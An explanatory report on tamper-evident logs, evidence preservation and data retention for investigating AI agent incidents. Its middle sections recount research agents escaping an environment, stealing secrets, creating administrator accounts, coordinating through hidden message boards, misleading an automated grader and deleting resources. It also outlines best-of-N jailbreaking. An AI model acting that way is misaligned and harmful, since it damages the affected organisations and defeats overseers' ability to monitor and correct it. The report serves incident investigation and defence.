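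In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log. In six cases, a log did not add a certificate it had promised to, and in four, it published inconsistent checkpoints. Ayer attributes only one of the 23 to a security compromise. Most came from design faults, such as accepting entries first and merging them into the tree later.

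A stored log can reveal a change as small as one bit. On June 30, 2021, Google's monitoring detected a problem in Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. One bit had flipped in the hash of a single entry when the log held about 65.6 million entries. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explains that DigiCert could not repair the log because it would have had to find data matching the damaged hash.

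This is good evidence that the method detects tiny changes. It also means that a failed proof does not establish tampering. If an AI company's log fails a check, the cause will probably be a software fault, and investigators will need the company's backups and change history to find out. If the company discovers such a fault, it should preserve the damaged tree and start a new one, because a quiet repair would look the same as a cover-up.

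The keeper's signature can also become unreliable if attackers obtain the signing key. *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* (Böck, 2020) reports that attackers gained access to the key of another DigiCert log through a flaw in its server-management software. They could have used the key to sign false checkpoints that appeared genuine. They could not have forged the signatures of outside witnesses, but the 2021 specification does not require witness signatures. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that users must treat a log as a trusted third party because it can show different versions to different users.

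Certificates are public, and each website's owner knows which ones it asked for. An AI company's log would instead hold confidential agent transcripts, and there may be nobody outside the company who knows what an entry should contain.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine several of these methods in a recorder for AI agents, released in September 2026. For each action, it stores what the agent proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved the action, what was executed, and what changed. It also stores the sources the agent consulted, its software versions, and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the chain of thought because that text raises privacy, intellectual property and contract concerns, and its format varies between models.

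The recorder links the events in a hash chain. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root with the previous result:

R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))

M_t is the root of the current tree, and R_t is the value the company publishes. If someone deletes a whole batch of 100, the next published value no longer matches. The Agent Audit Trail draft has a hash chain and optional signatures but no such batches.

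The chain and the trees contain only short records with hashes of the content. The recorder can encrypt the full content of each event with a separate key, so a company can decrypt three events for an auditor without revealing the rest. Limiting access this way works only while the company cooperates, because a court that obtained the key for a batch could decrypt every event in it.

The researchers tested the recorder on logs of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with each log at ten positions.

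| Type of tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, because no later event follows it to reveal the change, and it raised no false alarms. These results show that the software works as the mathematics predicts, but not how well it would resist a capable attacker. An attacker who controlled the whole log could also recalculate the Merkle trees, so their 100 percent detection rate holds only if the checker has the original hashes.

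The recorder is fast enough for this purpose. Recording an event typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured an increase of about 27 microseconds, although they write that the system "adds" 48. The slowest 1 percent of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder prepares and signs a transaction after each batch. It could do this in the background. They also replayed five real runs of a coding agent and measured a smaller increase of about 14 microseconds, though the runs contained only 38 events.

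The recorder also helped with searching. In a simulated attack, a keyword search of plain logs for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search of the recorder's policy field returned only the relevant entry. This benefit comes from the labelled fields, not the cryptography, so a company could get it from any well-organised log.

### What a public blockchain adds and costs

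Agent Flight Recorder publishes its values on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. Each entry contains a 32-byte value, a pointer to the previous one, and details such as the time and the sender, but nothing about what the agent did. Anyone can read the entry, and everyone sees the same one, so a company cannot give a regulator one value and METR another. The entry also survives if the company goes bankrupt.

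Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. For example, one firm's agent might delegate a task to another firm's agent, and the firms might later disagree about who authorised the damage. Witnesses would work only if both firms had already accepted them. Even with a blockchain, the parties need to know which account the recorder uses, so the company has to announce it reliably beforehand.

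The cost depends on how often the company publishes and which network it uses. The researchers measured the work required for 100 transactions on a test network and estimated the price from assumed fees. Publishing one value would cost about $6.89 on the main Ethereum blockchain and about a fifth of a cent on a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

| How often the company publishes | Values per day | Main Ethereum network | Cheaper network |
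|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After every 100 events, at a million events a day | 10,000 | $68,850 | $23 |
| Once a minute | 1,440 | About $9,900 | About $3.30 |
| Once an hour | 24 | About $165 | About 6 cents |

Fees vary widely, so these figures only indicate the scale. Publishing to the cheaper network is affordable even at short intervals, but many such networks depend on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator stops, the company can submit its transactions directly to the main network, but its latest records have no outside protection until it does. A company could also deliberately delay publication, and nobody would notice unless someone was watching for it.

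The researchers did not compare the blockchain with witnesses or timestamping services, so their results do not show that it works better than either. They accept that these alternatives may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. Such agreement will often exist in safety investigations, because a regulator can name the witnesses before anything goes wrong. Witnesses are therefore the better choice for these investigations, and a company could also add a daily entry on a blockchain at almost no cost.

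### What the proofs leave open

The proofs cover only changes made to an entry after the harness has written it, so they can't detect a tool call that was recorded falsely or an action that was never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest making their recorder harder to bypass by running its gateway on hardware that can attest to the software it runs, but they have not built this.

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that a log cannot prove that a search has returned every matching entry, so a selection from a complete log may still be incomplete. This limit would have applied to the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI ran the searches that selected the transcripts. With earlier checkpoints, METR could have confirmed that each transcript was unchanged, but it would have had to run the searches itself on a full copy of the log to confirm that they had missed none.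 Valsorda expects a design for searchable indexes with their own proofs to be ready before the end of 2026.

Missing content is easier to detect, because a transcript's hash remains in the tree even if the company loses or destroys the transcript. Since a checkpoint includes the number of records in the log, an outsider can pick record numbers at random and ask the company to produce those records with inclusion proofs. If 5 percent of the transcripts were gone, a random sample of 50 would include at least one missing transcript about 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^50).

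Someone has to make such requests, though, and experience with certificates shows that this is easily neglected. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certification authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare learned of them only when others reported them, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The news site Red Hot Cyber reports that Cloudflare had not set up regular checks of the public logs. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Outsiders could find this error because the logs were public, but few people outside an AI company could look through its transcripts.

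## How should the evidence from a flagged event be preserved, and who may open it?

Hashes and outside witnesses can reveal that someone has changed a transcript, but they don't cover evidence that was never logged, such as the files an agent left in its sandbox, the messages it posted on a shared service, or the model itself. Routine cleaning removes much of this evidence within hours, and responders trying to stop an attack may destroy more.

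Official guidance on digital evidence predates AI agents. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Grance and colleagues, 2006) divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. *Digital forensics, from evidence handling to admissibility*, by the security company Vectra AI, explains that documentation and chain of custody (the history of who held, copied or opened each item) span all four phases. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 distinguishes collecting a device from acquiring a copy of its data. An AI company will usually have to copy the data, because its agents run on shared or rented machines that it cannot remove and store.

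NIST (2006) recommends involving legal advisers as well as technical staff. According to Vectra AI, NIST also cautions against using the 2006 guide as a manual for forensic investigations. NIST's *Incident Response* resource page now lists separate documents on preserving evidence and on forensics in cloud systems. A company that runs agents still has to turn this general advice into its own procedure.

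### What disappears first

Investigators first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. MindMesh Academy's *Order of volatility and forensic tools*, a study guide for a security exam, puts the contents of the processor and the memory first, because a restart or shutdown erases them. Network connections and running programs come next, since they change constantly. Files on a disk last longer, although new data can overwrite them. Backup tapes and logs sent to another machine last longest.

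An agent's sandbox is often a container, an isolated group of programs that shares a machine with others. Many companies delete the container soon after the run ends, along with every file the agent created there. A shared service survives the run, but other agents keep changing it. A routine update can also replace the model or the monitor overnight.

Records of outside connections are also short-lived. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue says that firewall logs of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first. She is discussing employees who use AI tools without approval, but an agent that sent passwords to an outside address would leave the same kind of record. Wityak also describes companies that took three days to discover that they could not find a log, or had never kept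 it. A company can find such gaps in advance by picking a finished run at random and trying to collect all of its records.

Preservation should start automatically when the monitor raises an alert, because the evidence may be deleted before a reviewer sees it. In the invented case, suppose that the firm deletes each sandbox an hour after the run ends, and that the coding agent finished at 09:20. The monitor raised its alert at 09:41:50 and the reviewer opened it at 09:58:12, which left her 22 minutes to save the sandbox. If a longer queue had delayed her past 10:20, the firm would have lost that evidence.

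However, saving everything for every alert would be expensive. If a large company had 12,000 false alarms a day and each sandbox had 16 gigabytes of memory, saving the memory every time would take 192 terabytes a day. The company could suspend deletion and copy the transcript for every alert, but save the contents of memory and disks only for severe ones.

### The first hours

For a severe alert, the procedure could run as follows:

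1. Suspend deletion for the flagged run, for any parent or child agents, for other runs that used the same shared services, and for the network gateway's records. It is easy to narrow this later and impossible to widen it once the records are gone.
2. Cut the sandbox off from the network and pause it, but do not shut it down, because a shutdown erases the memory.
3. Copy the memory, the list of running programs and the open connections, then the disk.
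4. Copy the shared services the agent used, including their accounts, permissions, settings and logs.
5. Copy the whole transcript, the harness settings, the monitor's exact input and score, and the matching records from the gateway and the model server.
6. Save the weights of the model that acted, since a version name is useless if the weights are gone. Save the monitor's version, instructions and threshold too.
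7. Hash each copy as soon as it exists and enter the hash in a custody record. Seal the original and work on a second copy.
8. Then change passwords, delete accounts and rebuild machines.

Responders should copy the evidence from outside the sandbox, for example with the cloud provider's disk-copying function, because an agent with administrator rights could falsify the output of programs inside the sandbox.

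The last step cannot always wait. If the agent has already sent a working password to an outside address, someone should change that password at once and record the time and the old settings while doing so.

### Stopping harm at OpenAI

OpenAI faced this choice twice in July 2026. On July 5, its responders took the compromised software store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. These steps stopped the harm and kept the evidence together. The rebuilt store no longer had the message board, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this loss as a side effect. The old messages should still have been in the preserved storage. If responders had known what the board was for, they could have read the messages there before cyber evaluations resumed.

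The second response began on July 19. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. According to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets in that time, took control of an underlying machine and opened a copy of a machine's disk. At 17:11, before responders had begun to stop the runs, somebody deleted containers and storage volumes that the agents had created. OpenAI does not say who did this. If the agents did it, pausing the runs earlier would have preserved evidence as well as protecting security.

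Some of the most urgent material was outside the company. The agents had stored credentials and attack programs in another organisation's service, where the public could reach some of the files. OpenAI preserved these files before removing them. Within a day, Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files connected the two investigations.

Inside its own network, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The contents of a disabled repository can still be copied, but removing an account can erase the record of when it was created and what it could do, unless someone exports those details first. OpenAI also reimaged the machines it knew to be compromised, replacing the contents of their disks with clean software. It then began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

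OpenAI does not say in its technical report whether it copied the disks or memory of those machines before reimaging them. It may well have done so, since the security firm CrowdStrike was assisting and OpenAI later gave a detailed timeline for July 19. Copying a disk was possible on this system, since the agents used a copied disk themselves. If OpenAI made no copies, it lost traces of what the agents ran on those machines, and it may also have lost evidence of whether agents altered the message board on July 19 before OpenAI copied the board, which METR could not determine.

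Speed mattered because the agents could create new administrator credentials at any time, so each hour of delay gave them another chance to return. Responders in this position can copy one machine of each kind, reimage the rest, and record why they did so. Wityak similarly advises companies that decide not to fix a security risk immediately to record their reasons, the temporary protections, and a review date.

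OpenAI is drawing up clearer rules on who may decide to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Its examples do not include preserving evidence, but they should, because OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People working to that deadline will follow the instructions they have, and are unlikely to design a way to save a sandbox's memory.

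### A model that nobody could run

The research model was evidence too. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the known workloads using this family of models and locked the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model, moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. OpenAI told METR that the lock shut out its own researchers as well as the outside investigators.

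Encrypting the weights was better than deleting them, because encryption can be reversed. But while the model stayed encrypted, investigators could not test explanations for its behaviour, for example by giving it the same task with different instructions. A company could allow such tests by decrypting one copy on machines with no outside connection and simulating the services the agent would normally use. This would be slow to set up and somewhat risky, since the model had already escaped from one environment that OpenAI considered isolated. OpenAI could reasonably refuse such tests in the first weeks, but the case for refusing permanently is much weaker, because the experiment cannot be repeated without the model.

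The lockdown also shows why a custody record should list every copy. On July 29, six days after the first shutdown, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. Encrypting the same weights with a new key produces a file with a different hash, so the record needs the hash of the unencrypted weights as well.

### A custody record for the coding agent

The record below follows the evidence from the invented password case, with shortened hashes and times in UTC.

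| Time | Who | What happened | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September, 09:41:52 | Preservation program | Suspended deletion for run 4471, its sandbox, and the gateway and file-server records | |
| 09:43:10 | Preservation program | Item 1: copied the sandbox's memory and disk from outside the sandbox | 3fa1 |
| 09:43:25 | Preservation program | Item 2: copied the transcript, harness settings, and monitor's input and score | c806 |
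| 09:43:31 | Preservation program | Item 3: copied the shared folder's permissions and access list | 71de |
| 10:06 | E-03, evidence custodian | Checked items 1 to 3 and moved them to the evidence store; all hashes matched | |
| 10:11 | E-03 | Item 2a: made a working copy of item 2 with the passwords masked | e49b |
| 10:18 | E-03 | Item 4: saved the weights of Coder 3.2, and monitor 2.4 with its instructions and threshold | 08bc |
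| 13:15 to 13:55 | I-07, investigator | Read item 2 in full on the review machine; E-03 and L-02 (legal) approved; hash matched afterwards | c806 |
| 15 September, 08:50 | A-031, administrator | Asked to open item 3; E-03 refused, because A-031 had given the agent its access | |

The preservation program saved the folder's permissions almost 40 minutes before the reviewer decided to have the passwords changed, and well before an administrator closed the folder.

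The 13:15 entry protects both the firm and the investigator. If one of the old passwords later appears on the internet, the firm can see who opened the full transcript and who saw only the masked copy. The refused request also belongs in the record, because an investigator would want to know about it even if the administrator had an innocent reason for asking.

A gap in the custody record does not prove tampering. If the transcript in item 2 had spent two hours on a laptop with no entry in the record, an unchanged hash would show that it was intact, but not who had read it. The custody record should also go into a tamper-evident log with outside checkpoints, so that the custodian cannot edit it undetected.

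### A store that the agents cannot reach

On July 19, agents read 956 secrets, including master keys for the software store and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security tool. If a company had kept its evidence in the same cloud account, with the key among the same secrets, agents with this access could have read the evidence about their own actions and might have deleted it. OpenAI advises other companies to assume that models may attack security controls.

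An evidence store needs its own account and its own administrators, who should not also run the machines that the agents use. The preservation program should be able to add files to the store but not read or remove them, and the storage should be write-once as a further barrier. A second copy should be kept in another place under different administrators, so that neither a fire nor any one person can destroy both copies.

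If the evidence is encrypted, storage administrators can hold the files while another team holds the keys, so neither group can read the evidence alone. Many systems also require two people to approve each request to read the evidence, but an administrator who controls the approval software may be able to turn that requirement off.

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, makes the two-person rule a matter of mathematics. Suppose the key is the number 7. The key team picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line

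y = 7 + 5x

The three keyholders receive the values of y at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them can recover the line. The first two, for example, find a slope of 17 − 12 = 5 and a key of 12 − 5 = 7. One keyholder alone learns nothing useful, because a line through (1, 12) could have any key as its value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime number. The company can still open the store if one of the three keyholders is ill.

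When two keyholders combine their values, the full key exists on some machine. That machine should have no internet connection and erase the key afterwards. The store should log each opening, search, export and refusal, and someone who does not approve requests should read that log.

Keys and logs can't make the approvers careful. Somebody who approves 200 requests a day is probably not reading them, and two approvers with the same manager may share a reason to ignore a problem, so one approver should come from outside the team under investigation. Finding two approvers could take longer than the attack, so the reviewer on duty should be able to open a copy with the passwords masked without their approval. That copy is enough for most urgent decisions, and the full version can still require two approvers.

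OpenAI's monitoring system notifies security and research staff, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI does not explain in its technical report or the accompanying post who may open the preserved transcripts, how many people must approve, or whether it logs each opening. Publishing these details would reveal little to an attacker and would let outsiders judge whether the people under investigation could have handled the evidence.

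### What makes the evidence dangerous

An evidence store collects the worst material from thousands of runs in one place. The July incident shows how such material can be misused if it isn't locked away. While attacking OpenAI's own systems, the agents left signing-key material, the means to decrypt it and a program for forging credentials in a part of the software store that anyone on the network could read. On July 19, agents running on a different model found these files, decrypted the key and gave themselves administrator access. The same files were also evidence of how the first group had broken in.

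The danger from stored passwords and keys is the easiest to reduce. Once the owner replaces a password, the old one no longer works but still shows what the agent found. Companies should therefore have every credential in the evidence replaced, including those that belong to others. OpenAI did this in part when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials it had found.

Attack code becomes much less useful once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and customers have installed the fix. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found to the maker of the software store. Until customers have installed a fix, the evidence store may contain working attacks on software used by thousands of companies, so the part of a transcript that describes the flaw should stay under the strictest access rules.

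Personal data doesn't become harmless in this way, and some of it may belong to people who have never dealt with the company. In one case, agents downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public Hugging Face dataset. An investigator who saves those parts makes another copy of someone else's private files. Masking names in working copies means fewer people see them, but the sealed original still contains everything.

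Dangerous biological detail is the hardest case. If a monitor flags a model for explaining how to make a pathogen more harmful, the transcript may contain the explanation, and no software update can remove that danger. The reviewer on duty may need only the category, the monitor's reasons and a redacted extract. A biologist with permission can judge the full text on a machine that does not allow copying. If the text is as dangerous as the monitor suggested, the company may keep a single encrypted copy, because each additional copy increases the chance of a leak.

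Evidence can also leak through training. If a company's training software can read the evidence, a later model may learn the attack methods or passwords it contains. The store's administrators should therefore block all training systems from reading the store and keep the evidence out of researchers' ordinary transcript collections.

### Whether AI systems should read it

People cannot read this much evidence unaided, so barring AI systems from the store would leave most of it unread. After the incident, OpenAI used automated methods to search the reasoning and outputs of millions of past runs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI analysis let the company do in hours what would usually take days.

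Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The developers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator who pastes in attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so none of the attack data or the credentials in it left the company. METR had the same problem at OpenAI until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters for cyber work.

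Both solutions put an AI model that will handle attack code in the same place as a large supply of it. Some of the evidence may also affect the model that reads it. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes printed text designed to mislead the automated grader, and an AI analyst reading the transcript will see that text too. The agents' messages to each other are also a risk. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An analyst built on the same model might respond to such messages in the same way.

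These risks justify tight limits on the AI analyst, but not a ban. It should work on a copy, with no internet connection, no credentials of its own and only tools for searching and reading. It should not be able to approve access or change the custody record. The investigators should test it on transcripts that people have already read, and give a sample to a model from another developer, which may not share the first one's blind spots. They also need to keep the analyst's own transcript, because it shows what the analyst searched for and overlooked. That transcript will quote the passwords and attack code the analyst read, so it has to go into the evidence store too.

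## How long should records be kept, and what about privacy?

An AI company cannot know on the day of a run whether anyone will need the transcript. On about May 26, 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an early message board, but outside investigators did not start investigating the Hugging Face attack until July 29. A company that deleted every transcript after 30 days would have lost that run's transcript by June 25, two days before the first security alert. Other incidents in 2026 also came to light months after the runs that caused them.

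However, every stored conversation is a risk to the people in it. An intruder can steal it, a court can demand it, and an employee can read it without a good reason. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a coding agent's transcript may contain a firm's source code.

The right period therefore depends on whose data the record contains. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluations, not working for customers. A company can keep transcripts of such evaluations for a year or more with little effect on anyone's privacy, as long as it removes or restricts access to whatever the agents took from others. Choosing a period for customer conversations is harder, and the companies' published terms mostly cover these.

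### What the companies keep

Business customers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The table compares OpenAI's API terms with those in Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Kind of record | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
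| Flagged content | Longer than 30 days if the law requires it, or if reasonably necessary to protect the service or others from harm | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores | In the same logs, for the same period | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
| Under zero data retention | No customer content in the abuse logs, except images that may show child sexual abuse | No content stored, except where the law requires it or a safety system has flagged it |

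Anthropic may keep a safety score for five years after deleting the conversation behind it. The score would still show how often the monitor flagged a customer, but nobody could check whether the monitor was right. Anthropic's two pages also differ on how long it keeps ordinary content. In the article for businesses, Anthropic promises to delete it within 30 days, while the more recent developer page says Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for the most capable models.

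The 30-day limit often does not apply to agents that run on the provider's own machines. OpenAI stores these agents' working data until the customer deletes it, and Anthropic does the same with the agents' transcripts. Customers can also keep records for much longer than the provider's standard period. For example, Anthropic's compliance service for businesses stores transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, for six years by default when the agent runs on users' own machines.

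Consumers' chats remain stored until the user deletes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI then permanently deletes them within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for security or legal reasons or has already removed their link to the account. OpenAI may also keep temporary chats, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also gives 30 days for deletion, with retention periods of two years for flagged chats and seven years for their scores. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years in a form that no longer identifies the user.

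Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect violations of its rules, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Authorised employees may read flagged content on an internal review platform. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes separate logs that belong to the developer, who can switch them off. Magic Mirror Security, a security vendor, reports that users of the consumer version of Gemini can choose to keep their history for 3, 18 or 36 months.

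### Zero data retention and misuse across many requests

Zero data retention is a contract term under which a provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing, subject to stated exceptions. Only approved business customers can get it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. Even under this term, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers (programs that sort content by risk) and may keep a flagged session for up to two years. A false alarm can therefore leave a sensitive conversation in storage.

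Zero data retention also removes a check on the customer's own record. If a bank edits the transcript its harness wrote, the AI developer has no log to compare it with.

Some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. A monitor that checks each request alone and keeps no record may miss the pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention. By default, no employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, but they cannot alter the log that records each access.

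Many customers objected to the rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that it led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

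Both companies then proposed to leave the data with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, which are kept either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and may choose to share the content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud account and sends its flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and to offer eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready.

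In an article, DeepLearning.AI objects that keeping data from a company's employees does not keep it from the company's systems, because the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to read it. When the article appeared, neither company had explained in detail how this would work or published an independent audit of its design.

These designs should work well for investigations when the customer wants to know what happened, for example after someone has stolen its login or an agent has ignored an instruction to stop. They work badly when the customer is the attacker, who then holds the evidence and decides whether to share it. OpenAI's terms allow for this case by letting it withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. But it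 must first notify the customer in writing, which gives an attacker time to leave, and it cannot recover requests it never stored.

### The New York Times and the deleted chats

A lawsuit unrelated to safety can also change how long records are kept. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The Times wanted users' chats as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced those articles, but OpenAI was deleting chats at users' request. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete.

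The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans as well as the API, according to *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum. It did not cover the Enterprise or education plans. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI confirmed it had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, and that some users were angry to discover this. One user's complaint that a judge might read his deleted chats drew more than a million views.

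The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall had a reason to delete their chats, so the remaining chats might understate how often this happened. Nobody could test that argument once the chats were deleted. OpenAI replied that the publishers were speculating, and that the order made it break its promises to millions of people who had no part in the case. TechSpot's *OpenAI warns ChatGPT logs will be retained "indefinitely," blames court order* reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the demand excessive. OpenAI also told users that the order did not change its policy on training models with their data.

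The publishers had a real concern, but the order was broader than that concern required. A random sample of deleted chats, perhaps one in a thousand, would have shown whether they differed from the rest. In October 2025, the court approved the parties' agreement to end the order. OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted chats had ended on September 26. The chats it had already preserved remained available for the case, and it had to keep preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

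The dispute then turned to a sample of 20 million ordinary chats, from which OpenAI was to remove identifying details. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work, because nearly all the others were irrelevant. The publishers wanted the whole sample to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced articles and to test OpenAI's defences. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce all of it, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules sufficient protection.

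METR had a similar problem with the first transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had selected them by searching. Anyone who wants to know how common something is needs the unrelated records too. Those records also pose a privacy risk, since a chat about someone's job, town and illness may identify that person even without a name.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Replacing a name with a code does not take a transcript outside the law if someone can still link the code to the person. The regulation sets no general number of days. Instead, it sets three principles that bear directly on audit trails:

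- **Purpose.** A company must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Transcripts kept to investigate dangerous behaviour are not automatically available for training or advertising.
- **Minimisation.** The company may hold only the personal data that the purpose requires. If investigators need to know that an agent opened a medical file, they may not need the patient's name.
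- **Storage limitation.** The company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company may refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, as some AI laws do for a minimum period, or if it needs the data to bring or defend legal claims. Security is not a general exception to erasure, but the regulation recognises protecting networks and information as a legitimate interest, which can justify keeping logs in the first place. If a person objects, the company must show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests.

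A company can more easily justify keeping a flagged transcript for a long time than keeping millions of unflagged ones. A US court order does not by itself count as a legal duty under EU law, so a company that receives one needs another ground for keeping Europeans' deleted chats. The most obvious is the exception for legal claims.

GDPR protects personal data rather than business secrets, and it contains no general ban on keeping data for 30 days. Willing's claim that regulated firms could not adopt Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data violates GDPR is therefore too strong. Storage still creates a practical difficulty, because a bank has to account for every supplier that stores its clients' information. Anthropic normally processes API data on its customers' behalf, but a provider that decides to use the data for its own purposes takes on direct legal responsibility for that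 use.

### Keeping less without losing the proof

A company can reduce the conflict between long retention and privacy by keeping different parts of a record for different periods. For customers' agent runs, it might keep full transcripts for 90 days, then only a summary for two years. The summary should consist of fixed fields, such as the model version, the tools called, the times, the permissions and the monitor's score. A prose summary is less reliable, because its author has to guess what a later investigator will ask. With either kind of summary, the company could not run a better monitor over the transcripts after deleting them.

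If the monitor flags a run, the company would keep the full transcript for longer, perhaps two years. This protects most customers' privacy, but it preserves only what the monitor flagged, so the company should also keep a small random sample of unflagged runs.

Deletion is harder when the transcript is in write-once storage or on backup tapes. The company can deal with this by destroying an encryption key instead of the file:

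1. The harness encrypts each transcript with its own random key.
2. The tamper-evident log stores a hash of the encrypted file.
3. A separate system holds the key and destroys it when the retention period ends.
4. If a monitor flags the run or a court orders a legal hold, the company suspends the destruction of that key.

Once the encryption key is destroyed, nobody can read any copy of the encrypted file. The hash stays in the log, so the hash chain and the proofs for other records still work. The company should log who destroyed the key, when and under which rule, because otherwise a cover-up would look like routine deletion. The method fails if someone has kept a copy of the key or of the decrypted text, so a regulator may want evidence that no such copy exists before accepting this as erasure.

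Sometimes a company needs to withhold one field and show the rest. It can do this by hashing each field separately, together with a random number called a salt, and then hashing the results:

h_i = H(salt_i || value_i)

record hash = H(h_1 || h_2 || h_3 || h_4)

Suppose an auditor needs to see what the invented coding agent did but not which developer it was working for.

| Field | Value | What the auditor receives |
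|---|---|---|
| 1. Time | 09:14:07.322 | Value and salt |
| 2. Developer | D-208 | h_2 only |
| 3. Tool call | Read shared/passwords.txt | Value and salt |
| 4. Result | Success, 38 lines | Value and salt |

The auditor calculates h_1, h_3 and h_4, combines them with the supplied h_2, and compares the resulting record hash with the one in the log. If the company had changed the file name, the hashes would not match. The salt protects the developer's identity. If the company had 500 developers and used no salt, the auditor could quickly hash all 500 codes and see which one gave h_2. A random 128-bit salt makes this guessing impractical.

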